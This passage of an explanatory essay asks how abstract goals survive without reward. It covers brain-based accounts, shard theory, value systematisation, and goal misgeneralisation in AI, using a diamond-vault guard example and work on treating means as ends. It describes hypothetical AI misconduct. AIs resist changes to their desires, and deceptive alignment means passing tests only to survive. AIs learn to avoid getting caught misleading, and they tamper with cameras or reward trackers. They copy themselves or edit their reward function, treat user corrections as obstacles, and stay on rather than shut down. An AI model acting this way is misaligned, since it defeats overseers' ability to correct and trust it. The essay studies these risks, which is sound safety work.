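In his account, most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns to predict what a person will see, hear and read. By doing this, it forms concepts such as justice, largely from what other people say. Deeper structures called the basal ganglia learn by trial and error from reward, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, makes plans.

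A concept can first gain value by association. The brain's estimate of reward carries over between concepts it represents as similar, so if people keep mentioning independence alongside things a child already likes, she will come to like independence too. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way. Association could supply the initial value of 10, but it wouldn't protect that value from extinction.

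Primary reward is strong when a person lacks food, water or shelter. Once she has them, it becomes sparse, and many different courses of action would bring her about the same amount of it. Millidge suggests that she then falls back on asking what she *should* do. Her culture supplies the answer through concepts such as bravery and honesty. The prefrontal cortex can plan directly from such a concept, without comparing rewards, by prompting the predictive part of the brain for what a brave or an honest person would do next, much as a user prompts a language model.

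Slack may explain much of everyday idealism, but in these cases the ideal only decides between options that serve the low-level objectives equally well, so it doesn't override them. Millidge expects cultural roles to lose their hold when they endanger basic necessities, such as food. If slack were the full explanation, the hold of Marion Wallace Dunlop's cause on her should have weakened with every meal she refused during her hunger strike in Holloway.

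Another part of the account fits her better, in which the cortex also sends signals back to the regions that produce reward. Millidge thinks this is useful because these older regions follow crude rules that the cortex can correct, for example when it recognises that a snake is only a photograph. The same connection would let a concept in the cortex attach reward to the actions that satisfy it, and this reward would train the prefrontal cortex to pursue the concept further. This is the loop in the toy calculation. It is also an override, because the goal acts on the reward signal, and it could continue while a person was hungry.

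The snake example is weaker support than it looks, because there the cortex cancels a false alarm. A hunger striker does need food, so her cortex would have to outweigh a correct signal. The experiments on goals acting as rewards will provide some evidence about whether self-generated reward is large enough to do that.

### Status and approval as primary rewards

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, objected that there is less slack than Millidge supposed. A person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress her friends, and Byrnes put this in the same category as eating when hungry. He also suggested that people's ideals, meaning their wishes about what to want, are more coherent than their appetites because the ideals come disproportionately from the drive for social status, while the appetites come from hunger, laziness, sex and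 hundreds of other sources. In an example he borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander, people intend to study Swahili but don't, because thinking about studying it is rewarding and actually studying it is not.

If Byrnes is right, a hunger strike is partly a contest between innate drives. The striker's cause determines which actions will earn her comrades' admiration, but much of its force comes from her desire to be admired. She overrides her hunger but not primary reward as a whole, and her choice is the same kind as the patient agent's. As with the suffragettes' medals, testing this would require measuring the reward from admiration separately from the fast.

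Millidge agreed that status brings primary reward even to people whose bodily needs are met, but he didn't think the drive for status directly explains almost all behaviour. He thought people act on more complex values, or at least pursue status through them. Byrnes then agreed that the drive's influence wasn't always direct. He said his social drives and experiences had taught him to think well of acting with integrity, and that he now felt some motivation to do so even when he knew he wouldn't get caught if he didn't, though this motivation wasn't always sufficient.

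They therefore agree more than it first appears. Both think innate drives help give a concept its value, and that the concept can then motivate people by itself. But people get no approval for integrity that nobody sees, so its value ought to fade.

A person may still value integrity when nobody is watching, partly because integrity is an abstract concept. Suppose approval is worth 10 and somebody is watching on 3 occasions out of 10. If her value function has a single entry for integrity, it will hover around 3, and she will have some motivation to be honest when she is alone. If it has separate entries for integrity with and without witnesses, they will settle at 10 and 0. So a broad concept can keep its value in cases that bring no reward, because the learner counts them together with cases that do. This effect lasts only until the learner separates the cases, which would improve its predictions.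 It is a weak kind of override because it depends on an error that further learning could correct.

### Learning that pauses

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives a different explanation, in which part of the brain stops learning when nobody else is present. He introduces it with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and would permanently save 100,000 people from contracting HIV. The offers then get worse, and by the tenth day pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever know whether he pressed it. He would press it on the first day and refuse on the tenth.

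Byrnes contrasts himself with an AI in training whose reward depends only on what others can observe from outside. The AI learns in small matters that breaking rules without getting caught is rewarded, and gradually extends the lesson to larger ones. Byrnes doesn't learn this from Omega because the very thought of the aliens suffering triggers a negative reward, which he considers as real as the one from stubbing his toe. He calls rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts "non-behaviorist".

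But he has never met an alien, and his brain probably has no innate detector for them. He hypothesises that the brainstem recognises other people by simple signs such as faces and voices, and that a learned model picks up which of his thoughts go with those signs. The model still responds to thoughts about others when the signs are absent, but it updates only when they are present, so people don't unlearn when alone the compassion they learned around others.

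This account explains more than the broad concept of integrity did, because it works even for someone who knows she is unobserved. It combines two rows of the table. A learned concept generates part of the reward, and the brain shields that concept from experiences that would otherwise extinguish it. Byrnes offers the account as a simplified sketch, and much of it is untested.

Self-confirming signals of this kind can also preserve unwanted reactions, such as a phobia of spiders. The mere idea of a spider can cause strong bodily arousal, which then seems to confirm that spiders warrant it. This corresponds to the toy calculation with 100 per cent of the value returned. According to Byrnes, thousands of harmless encounters may fail to correct the fear, and correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. A goal's persistence is therefore no evidence that the person would endorse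 it on reflection.

A commenter on the post estimated that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing Omega's button. The commenter thought most people behave well because they depend on others and expect to be caught if they behave badly. Byrnes agreed with nearly all of this. He uses human kindness to show that such motivation is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is.

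Another commenter pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw their suffering every day and felt little about it. They thought that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, and that people feel it viscerally only after long exposure. Byrnes replied that innate drives make people want to absorb culture, especially from people they regard as high-status. He said that moral movements draw on compassion, spite, justice and other innate motives, and that nobody campaigns about whether trees have an odd or an even number of leaves. Some rules about food and dress seem nearly as arbitrary, but people who keep them usually earn approval from others who do, so these rules don't settle whether the force comes from culture or from innate drives.

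### Avoidance, and when to stop

Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. In his post, he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", meaning that an agent avoids an experience because it foresees that the reward would change what it wants. Another of his examples is a man several years into a project to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed.

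This is a clear case of an agent protecting its goal by avoiding the reward that would retrain it. Avoidance is less useful to a hunger striker, because she gets hungry whatever she does. But she can refuse meals, and each time she does, she avoids the relief of eating, which might be the strongest reinforcement for giving up.

Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps them, so Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to prevent changes to their desires by default. He doesn't think this is inevitable, since people are often glad about how their desires have changed over the decades. A commenter doubted that the human example applies to much more intelligent systems, arguing that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of preserving them.

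This gives programmers a dilemma about how far reward should shape an AI's desires. If reward shapes them too much, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting, they come to fit mistakes in the reward as well as what the programmer intended. An AI whose reward included human feedback might learn to force people to give good feedback, for example by kidnapping their families. If the programmer stops the shaping, the AI keeps whatever desires it has at that moment, which may depend on the order in which it learned things or even on the random numbers used to start training. Those desires will also rest on fuzzy concepts that could shift as the AI learns more. Byrnes considers such shifts the more serious danger of under-sculpting, or shaping the desires too little, and they are related to the question of what a goal refers to.

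A programmer can't count on stopping training after the AI has learned the intended goal and before it has learned to exploit the reward, because the AI may not learn the intended goal first. Byrnes compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the AI to keep track of what another person believes, and he expects it to learn the second one first, because people become annoyed when they catch it misleading them. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong goal. A commenter added that the two terms suggest a safe middle, although a system may well have both problems at once.

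A more selective proposal is for a programmer to find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI, set its value very high by hand, and stop any other desire from becoming comparably strong. This would give an abstract goal as much force as the programmer liked, without support from reward. Byrnes once outlined such a plan and has since become more pessimistic about it. In his terms, any learned goal that persists despite contrary reward is under-sculpted, whether the goal is honesty or something nobody chose.

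### What reward reinforces

Byrnes's dilemma assumes that more training brings an agent's desires closer to the reward. In 2022, Alex Turner described reward as a signal that strengthens whichever computations led to it, and argued that a trained agent does not, in general, try to get reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running just before, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again and less inclined to deal with rubbish. A robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thought that people usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems directly because doing so would likewise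 make them stop caring about, say, their dogs.

Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner argued that this guarantee requires agents to explore in a way that no sensible agent would. For example, a person who explored this way would travel across the world to try cocaine.

Researchers and commentators dispute how widely Turner's argument applies. He was writing about policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from gwern, a pseudonymous writer, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent wouldn't have thoughts about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen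 them, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

Turner's argument makes it plausible that a learned goal can differ from the reward, but it doesn't show that the goal would survive a change in what is rewarded. Suppose the person stops pressing the button for rubbish and starts pressing it for watering plants. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, an action that earns 0 produces no update, so the robot's habits with rubbish don't fade as they would in the temporal-difference calculation. The robot becomes less likely to act on them only because it becomes more likely to water plants. Many versions subtract an average reward first, so an action that earns 0 falls below the average and the habit weakens. The goal might therefore survive if its reward simply stopped, but it would be less likely to survive if something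 else were rewarded, unless the robot foresaw the change and avoided the plants.

### Competing motives

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in the same year. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes shards as subagents that each have their own motivation, and whose interactions and "negotiations" determine the whole agent's goals. Different situations activate different shards.

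On this view, an abstract goal can override hunger even if it is weaker, because other motivations can add to it. Suppose hunger has a strength of 6, and the cause, pride and loyalty to friends have strengths of 3, 2 and 2. The last three total 7, which is enough to outweigh hunger, though none of them could do so alone. The theory also allows for cases without conflict, since a motivation that the situation doesn't activate has no influence.

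Byrnes gives an everyday example of how one motive can bring in another. A person who feels sick has to order a cake for next week. The thought of cake repels her, though she knows she will enjoy it when it comes. She may place the order anyway by thinking of herself as someone with foresight who makes sensible decisions. That thought has a positive value of its own, which can keep her motivated through the phone call. Similarly, a hunger striker might think about the kind of person she is instead of about food.

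Abstract goals may also have a structural advantage over momentary aversions. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagines that the quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. The smell is a reason to avoid the passage, but not a reason to avoid wearing a mask. But a goal about the future gives a person a reason to keep it, because abandoning it would make the future worse by the goal's own standard. If hunger works like the smell, it gives a hunger striker no reason against distracting herself from it, while a plan to stop caring about the vote would strike her as a betrayal.

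None of this explains why the cause still has a strength of 3 after years without success. Shard theory mainly describes how motives combine, and it needs one of the mechanisms in the table to explain why they persist. Combined with such a mechanism, it describes the sense of override in which a learned value outweighs what reward supports.

### Reward as evidence

In temporal-difference learning, an agent has to experience something before the value it assigns to that thing changes. People seem to be more flexible. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of somebody who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The person has drawn an inference without receiving any new reward.

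De Font Reaulx proposes that rewards are observations of a hidden quantity called basic value, and that the agent's target is basic value rather than reward. Basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and it doesn't have to correspond to anything real. In an example from the slides, a man called Kurt optimises for holiness, and we could fully explain his psychology even if holiness didn't exist.

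An agent like this could be slow to abandon an abstract goal simply because it started out confident. As another toy calculation, suppose its belief that independence is worth 10 carries as much weight as 80 observations. Twenty occasions without reward would lower the estimate only to 8 (800 divided by 100), which is close to the other results. The agent overrides the reward signal much as an engineer disregards a faulty gauge, but it doesn't override what it takes the signal to measure. Enough contrary evidence would still change its estimate.

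### Value systematisation

Goals can also gain force when an agent reinterprets the values it already has. Ngo defines value systematisation as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physicists' discovery that Newtonian mechanics is a special case of general relativity. Someone with many separate worries about harm to nature may become an environmentalist, and someone who liked winning games as a child may come to want large-scale achievements. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which treats many different moral intuitions as concerns about welfare.

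Suppose a woman resents her low wages, her exclusion from a university and the way a magistrate spoke to her. If she comes to see all three as political inequality, every experience that supported her narrower values can also support the broader value of political equality. That value also applies to situations she has never been in, such as imprisonment. As with integrity, the concept's breadth lets it persist through cases that bring no reward.

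Systematisation trades simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, or keeping existing values and goals as they are. He suggests that neural networks may be subject to both pressures, because training tends to favour simple solutions that generalise well but changes a network only a little at a time. He describes the idea as very speculative.

A commenter asked why an agent that cares about three things would come to value, for its own sake, a fourth that summarises them, when it could use the fourth as a shortcut and go on caring about the three. On this view, people value the summary itself only because they lose track of which values were means and which were ends. The preference for simplicity would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the values it simplified. Ngo replied that the narrower values are often too poorly defined to keep unchanged. Someone who values honesty and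 kindness may not know exactly what counts as lying, and may have no way to decide when the two conflict. A broader value can settle these questions, but it changes the narrower ones in the process.

The commenter's counterexample was a person who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Learning the machine's purpose gives this person no reason to want anything different. Ngo answered that the gear will wear down and need replacing, and the person may then discover that she cared about whichever gear drives the piston. The commenter regarded this as learning what she had valued all along. It is hard to think of an observation that would decide between the two views, but Ngo's explanation seems more natural for honesty or equality than for gears, because those concepts are vague from the start.

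Systematisation mostly overrides other learned values. Ngo notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food, so a hunger striker's cause probably doesn't absorb her hunger, and she needs some other source of force to resist the hunger. Systematisation can also weaken an abstract goal. A person who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to welfare, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo worries that, in a similar way, an AI system that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematise these into gaining influence over people. A system that valued obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value high reward itself, although he doubts this would last, because it is unclear what high reward means after training ends.

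Ngo also describes the opposite process, which he calls value concretisation. An AI might learn to value acquiring resources in general, then be trained further in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn as much reward there as valuing resources, and if the narrower goal were simpler for the network to represent, the broader one could disappear.

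## Theory: whether an abstract goal stays tied to what it was meant to refer to

An AI system that once valued resources in general and now values only money can still pursue money very hard. What a goal refers to depends less on its strength than on which goals can be told apart using the training data and on the concepts the agent uses to describe the world.

### A diamond in a vault

Suppose a company trains an agent to guard a diamond in a vault by controlling the vault's doors, locks and alarms. At the end of each episode, an overseer looks at a camera image and gives a high reward if the diamond is still there and a low one if it isn't. (The Alignment Research Center used a similar vault in 2021 to ask how people could find out what an AI system knows.) In 950 of the 1,000 training episodes, the diamond stays in the vault, the camera shows it and the reward is high. In the other 50,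 a thief takes the diamond, the camera shows an empty stand and the reward is low.

The agent could have learned to keep the diamond in the vault, to keep a diamond on the camera, or to get a high reward. All three goals fit every episode, including the 50 thefts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the data is

P(goal | data) ∝ P(goal) × P(data | goal)

The last factor is the same for all three goals, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. A learner that starts with probabilities of 20 per cent for the diamond, 50 per cent for the camera and 30 per cent for the reward will still have them after 1,000 episodes, or after a million more of the same kind.

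If the data can't determine which goal a neural network learns, the result depends on the network's structure, its random starting point, the order of its training and any tendency of training to favour simple solutions. To illustrate that tendency, suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its prior probability, although a network doesn't keep a list of such probabilities. A goal that is 10 bits shorter is then 1,024 times as likely. "The camera shows a diamond" could easily be the shorter goal for this agent, because it receives the picture as input but has to infer the diamond.

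To separate the goals, someone has to create an episode that satisfies one but not the other. For example, a thief might take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera.

| Episode | Diamond present | Camera shows a diamond | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | Yes | Yes | High |
| Ordinary theft | No | No | Low |
| Photograph, overseer opens the vault | No | Yes | Low |
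| Photograph, overseer looks only at the camera | No | Yes | High |

The episode is evidence against the camera goal if the overseer opens the vault, but against the diamond goal if the overseer looks only at the camera. In the second case, the company would have done better to leave the episode out.

Even an overseer who opens the vault can't rule out that the network's goal is to get a high reward. Suppose the overseer catches seven of ten episodes with photographs. The diamond goal fits seven of the ten rewards, the camera goal fits three, and the reward goal fits all ten. No reward data can count against the reward goal, so the company would have to rely on other evidence, such as an examination of the network itself, or on a prior that makes this goal unlikely.

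### Three ways to fit the base objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system "pseudo-aligned" if its learned goal agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably on future data. A system is "robustly aligned" if the two also agree in new conditions. They define a system's behavioural objective as the one that a perfect analysis of its behaviour would recover. A guard that cares about the diamond and a guard that cares about the camera may behave identically throughout the 1,000 episodes, in which case no analysis of that behaviour could tell them apart.

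A system that keeps scoring well across a wide range of training could relate to the base objective in one of three ways. It could internalise the objective, so that training builds "diamond present" into its own goal. It could learn the objective as a fact about the world and have a goal that points to this knowledge, roughly "do whatever the training is meant to reward", which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment. Or it could know the objective equally well but pursue it only as a means to something else, which is deceptive alignment.

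The differences would appear if the company sold the diamond and bought a ruby. A guard that had internalised the old objective would keep caring about diamonds until further training changed it. One whose goal pointed to the objective would switch to the ruby as soon as it learned of the sale. A deceptive guard would also switch, as long as switching suited its real goal.

So a test like the photograph can mislead whether a system passes or fails. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of comments on a draft of Ngo's essay, Adam Gleave proposes judging a system by whether it pursues the intended goal in an unseen environment. Ngo answers that a system might fail because it isn't clever enough or because the test was badly chosen, and might pass only because it realises that it must pass to survive. To interpret the result, the tester needs a hypothesis about what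 is going on inside the system.

None of the three ways guarantees that the company gets what it wanted, because they all concern the base objective, which may differ from that. If the overseer never opens the vault, the base objective is closer to "the overseer sees a diamond", and a guard that has internalised it perfectly could meet it by showing the overseer a photograph of a diamond.

### Goals stated in an agent's own concepts

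In Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, what a goal means in a new situation depends on the agent's concepts. On this view, an agent formulates its goals in whatever concepts it has, which may concern its own thinking or rules of conduct as well as outcomes in the world. When those concepts come to cover something new, the goals apply to it too. For example, an agent trained in a simulation might carry its attitudes towards simulated objects over to their counterparts in the much larger real world.

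Ngo gives the example of somebody trained to become the most important person in their tribe, who then learns that there are a million tribes. They might still want to be the most important person in their tribe, or they might want to be the most important person they know of. Both goals fit everything that happened before the discovery.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, says evolution would have selected equally well for either goal, so which one a person has is basically random. He adds that "the most important person" may be more likely because it is simpler than "the most important person in the tribe". The prior again determines the goal, but the simpler goal isn't always the broader one or the intended one. The tribesman's simpler goal covers the whole world, while the guard's may cover only one camera.

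Ben Garfinkel, another commenter, didn't find it natural to call this generalisation at all. Part of the trouble is that the word suggests success. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, proposes using it without that suggestion, so that "the agent generalises to doing X" means only that the agent does X when conditions change. In the tribe example, neither version of the goal is a success or a mistake, because evolution had no intentions. A designed agent can be mistaken in this sense because its designers did have intentions.

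Another of Ngo's examples is an agent that answers questions about the internet but can't edit it. It might develop the goal of predicting the world or the goal of understanding it. While the agent can only read, both goals lead to the same actions. Once it can act, they lead to different ones, because a world that the agent controls is easier to predict but not necessarily better understood. Kokotajlo is not persuaded by this distinction and asks what understanding is. He imagines evolving an AI that can move around, selecting for accurate predictions. He expects the early winners to walk into a pitch-black hole, where they can predict everything they see. This fully satisfies the goal "make accurate predictions" but is useless to anyone who wanted to learn about the world.

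A goal can be about the wrong thing even in a system that does no planning. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research, makes this point with a version of the maze example in which one agent cares about exits, another cares about exit signs, and neither searches through plans. He thinks people are arguably more like the second agent.

### When the concepts change

Besides encountering new objects, an agent may replace the concepts it uses to describe the world. In 2011, Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent defines its goal in terms of one model of the world, then adopts a better model that doesn't contain the things its goal was about.

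Suppose the guard's old model has two states, diamond present and diamond absent. The guard then learns some chemistry, and its new model distinguishes the original diamond, a laboratory-grown diamond of the same size and shape, a glass copy and an empty stand. The old goal leaves the values of these four states undefined. For simple models with a finite number of states, de Blanc proposed looking for the translation between old and new states that makes the two models behave most alike, so that the same actions lead to matching states and observations. The agent then uses this translation to assign its old values to the new states.

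If the guard could only look at the stone and weigh it, the laboratory-grown diamond would match "diamond present" perfectly and receive its full value. The glass copy looks right but weighs less, so it would match neither old state well and might receive a value in between. The empty stand would match "diamond absent". This translation is sensible, but the owner may want the original stone back because she inherited it from her grandmother. The method can preserve only the distinctions that the old model made, and that model did not distinguish between stones that look and weigh the same.

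Ngo is less worried about crises of this kind. In a footnote to *AGI safety from first principles*, he asks readers to imagine leaving a simulation for a real world quite similar to it. They would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships, even after learning that their earlier meals weren't real. This is a fair description of how people would react, but it depends on the two worlds being similar. A person who woke in a world without food or other people would find it much harder to decide how to act on their old wishes.

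In 2020 John Wentworth described the same difficulty from the side of the people whose goals an AI is supposed to serve, and called it the pointers problem. People value things they never observe directly. The owner of the diamond sees a picture or a glint of light and infers that there is a diamond. In her model of the world, the diamond is what statisticians call a latent variable, one that is inferred rather than directly observed. Other people's happiness and a friend's loyalty are latent variables too. She wants the diamond to really be there, which is different from wanting to believe that it is.

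An AI that worked for her would have to find the variable in its own model that corresponds to the diamond in hers, though its model might be far more detailed and organised differently. It can learn a great deal from her judgements, but they depend on her beliefs, and if it matches them too closely it will learn "she believes that the diamond is there" instead of "the diamond is there". Some things she cares about might have no counterpart in its model. If she wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace and there are no ghosts, a more accurate model won't contain one, and somebody has to decide what would count as respecting her wish.

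### Subgoals and the states that satisfy them

A hierarchical agent has this problem at every level. The high level usually describes a subgoal coarsely, so that many different detailed states count as reaching it, and the low level gets its reward for reaching any of them.

Suppose the guard has two levels. The high level sets the subgoal "vault secure", and the low level earns a pseudo-reward if the door is locked and the camera shows a diamond. The door may be locked or unlocked, the camera may or may not show a diamond, and the diamond may be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Two of them satisfy the subgoal, one with the diamond present and one with it absent. If the low level receives a penalty of 5 for watching over the diamond all night and a penalty of 1 for putting up a photograph, it will learn to put up the photograph.

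The high level may notice. It learns what "vault secure" is worth from what happens after it gives the command. If a diamond that is still there in the morning is worth 10 and the low level uses the photograph on a fraction p of nights, the command is worth

10 × (1 − p)

Suppose the high level could instead send the diamond to a bank, an option worth 6. It would switch when p rose above 0.4. Below that, it would keep giving the original command, even if the low level often fulfilled it in an unintended way, because that command was still the best one available. The high level can learn to switch only if its own reward depends on the diamond. If it also learns from the camera, the photograph doesn't reduce its reward, so it will never switch.

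A more detailed subgoal would help. If the high level also required the right weight on a pressure plate under the stand, a photograph wouldn't be enough. But subgoals are useful because they let the high level ignore most details, and this benefit shrinks as it has to specify more of them.

Training a learned optimiser is similar in some ways to managing a worker. A manager rewards a worker by results, and a training process selects a neural network by results, so the worker or the network may end up pursuing something that produced good results in the past. Learned optimisers differ from hierarchical reinforcement learning in two important ways. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a designer or the high level of the system states the subgoal, so anyone can compare it with what was intended, but a learned goal isn't stated anywhere. The high level can also issue a different subgoal at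 the next step, while a learned goal can be corrected only by further training on cases that reveal the mistake. Hubinger and colleagues also warn against thinking of a learned optimiser as a subagent inside the network, because the whole network is the optimiser.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed using two levels to keep AI agents on their users' goals. The low level optimises measurable signals from the world, and the top level adjusts which signals count based on user feedback. If a user asked to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The forum post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* replies that if "steps taken" means steps registered by a wearable tracker, the agent could get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

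A user who found the tracker on a paint shaker would complain, and the reward could then change, as Silver and Sutton intend. This seems a good answer for small mistakes, but the post's main objection concerns plans that can't be undone. An agent that plans ahead judges each plan by its learned value function, and the reward corrects that function only after the agent has carried out the plan. If the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function, the correction comes too late. The post also predicts that a sufficiently capable agent would treat the user's corrections as one more obstacle to plan around.

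### Means treated as ends

The proxies so far, such as the camera picture and the tracker, stopped matching the goal because somebody could fake them. An agent can also pursue a real step towards the goal in place of the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when a reward function mixes people's terminal goals, which they want for their own sake, with their instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else.

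The paper opens with the example of an assistant that learns what Alice wants from her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, perhaps because she enjoys them, or perhaps because they are healthy, even though she dislikes them. If she dislikes them but the assistant concluded that she enjoys them, it would cook her more vegetables, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

The mathematical model has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", and can be illustrated with a farm. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, winter, which has a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move, it has a small probability ε (epsilon) of reaching the instrumental state, ploughing, which has a reward of −1. Moving again takes it to the terminal goal, the harvest, which has a large reward M. The agent can stay in the ploughing state indefinitely, but after the harvest it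 always returns to winter.

If ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on spends one step ploughing, one harvesting and an average of 100 in winter in each cycle, so its average reward is 99/102, or 0.97. An agent that ploughs forever averages −1, the worst possible average. Now suppose the agent trains on a reward function that is correct except that it gives ploughing 5 instead of −1.

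| What the agent does | True average reward | Average under the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving on to the harvest | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Ploughs forever | −1 | 5 |

The agent will plough forever. Harvesting still gives by far the highest reward of any single step, but after each harvest the agent must go through another long winter, while ploughing gives a reward at every step.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of this mixing, β (beta), by

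faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

up to a shift and a change of scale. Value here means how much better off an agent acting optimally will be in the long run for being in that state. Ploughing has a high value because a harvest follows. With the numbers above, the agent abandons the harvest once β exceeds about 0.02, so a reward function that is 97 per cent correct would be enough to produce the worst result. With a shorter winter, averaging 15 steps, and a harvest worth 20, β has to exceed about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent will plough forever if M is large enough and ε small enough.

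The mistake can arise from a standard way of learning rewards from people. A person chooses the better of two short pieces of behaviour, and the method assumes that the person is comparing the total reward within each piece. But people also consider where each piece leads. If both pieces start in the same state and last for one transition, the starting state cancels out and the choice depends entirely on the values of the two states that follow. The method treats these values as rewards. Marklund and colleagues show that with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is the extreme case, β = 1. Longer pieces give a mixture of reward and value.

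They expect trouble in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit but some state with high value and poor reward is easy to revisit. They suggest the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute and works up to longer periods. A therapist that earned reward for each short success, and nothing more once the patient was cured, would earn the most by never moving on to longer periods.

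In another of their cases, people want an AI to shut down, and its learned reward also gives it something for each step towards shutting down. The AI might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps. This differs from the usual worry, which is that an AI would avoid being switched off because it can't achieve its goal afterwards.

The theorems about the agent's behaviour apply only to the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues leave a general result for future work, and say that their definition of mixing is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress safely, by adding rewards for intermediate states without changing which policy is best. In the simplest version, the agent gains 5 for entering a promising state and loses 5 for leaving it, so staying there earns nothing extra and going round in a circle adds up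 to zero. This works when a designer adds the rewards deliberately, but a reward function learned from people's choices doesn't include the matching deductions for leaving.

Evolution may have turned hunger from a means into an end. Marklund and colleagues mention work on how reward functions might evolve, which suggests that animals learn faster when they want food and play for their own sake, although both serve genetic fitness only indirectly. If so, both hunger and the abstract goal that a hunger striker sets against it are proxies for something else, though hunger has a much longer record of being a good one.

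### Concepts learned from people

A good reply to much of this is that an AI trained on human writing will already have human concepts. Evolution selected animals that had no concept of genetic fitness, so it could hardly have made them value it. A language model learns from millions of sentences about honesty, diamonds and theft before anyone trains it with rewards. Reward training then has to attach a goal to an existing concept, which is easier than creating both at once. If many different learners form much the same concept of a diamond because it is useful for prediction, the AI's concept is likely to be close to its owner's.

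The vault calculation strengthens this reply. If 1,000 episodes can't shift the prior, they can't shift it away from the intended goal either. A model that had read a lot about guarding diamonds and very little about guarding pictures of diamonds might start training with a 90 per cent probability for the intended goal, and it would finish with the same probability.

However, "the camera shows a diamond" and "the overseer thinks there is a diamond" are human concepts, just as "there is a diamond" is. Any model that understands burglary films has all three. So even if a model learns human concepts easily, we can't infer which of them will become its goal. Learning them easily also makes deceptive alignment easier, since a system can't pretend to pursue an objective that it doesn't understand.

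An early advantage may not last either. Suppose the model starts at 90 per cent for "diamond present" and 10 per cent for "overseer satisfied", with an assumed error rate of one reward in ten under either goal. If a photograph fools the overseer once, the two goals become equally likely. After a second mistake, "overseer satisfied" is at 90 per cent. A real network wouldn't update this neatly, and the mistakes matter only if they occur in training. But a more capable agent will try more things, so it is more likely to come across them.

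A learner can also know a concept without caring about it. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream and get it. An observer with no social instincts would learn that the queue leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wanted some. But they would have no new reason to join the queue unless they already liked ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed got his. The post accepts that today's language models are a partial exception, because their first stage of training teaches them to produce what people would write, so they pick up people's ways of behaving along with the facts. It argues that agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning would not pick up those behaviors in this way.

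Another response is to require less of the goal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motivations that matter most for safety are motivations to reject dangerous courses of action, and that an AI need not care about the same long-term outcomes as people do. Its concepts could even be quite unlike ours, as long as they led it to refuse in practice. A guard that will not tamper with cameras is safer than one that only loves diamonds, and it doesn't need to know whether a laboratory-grown stone counts as a diamond. But it still needs a concept of tampering that covers methods nobody thought of during training. A guard that had learned about tampering only from photographs might see nothing wrong with adjusting the lights to make an empty stand appear to sparkle.

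## Laboratory experiments on people and animals

The high level of a hierarchical agent can get the low level to pursue a subgoal such as "vault secure" by giving it a pseudo-reward. Accounts of how people act for abstract goals depend on the brain doing something similar. If a cause can motivate a hunger striker without any external reward, something in her brain must treat progress towards that cause as rewarding.

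Experimenters have looked for such a signal and have also set people's goals against tempting food. Participants play computer games for a few cents or turn down a snack. Because these conflicts are mild, the results are better evidence about whether goals can act as rewards at all than about how much hunger a goal can outweigh.

### A package that jumps

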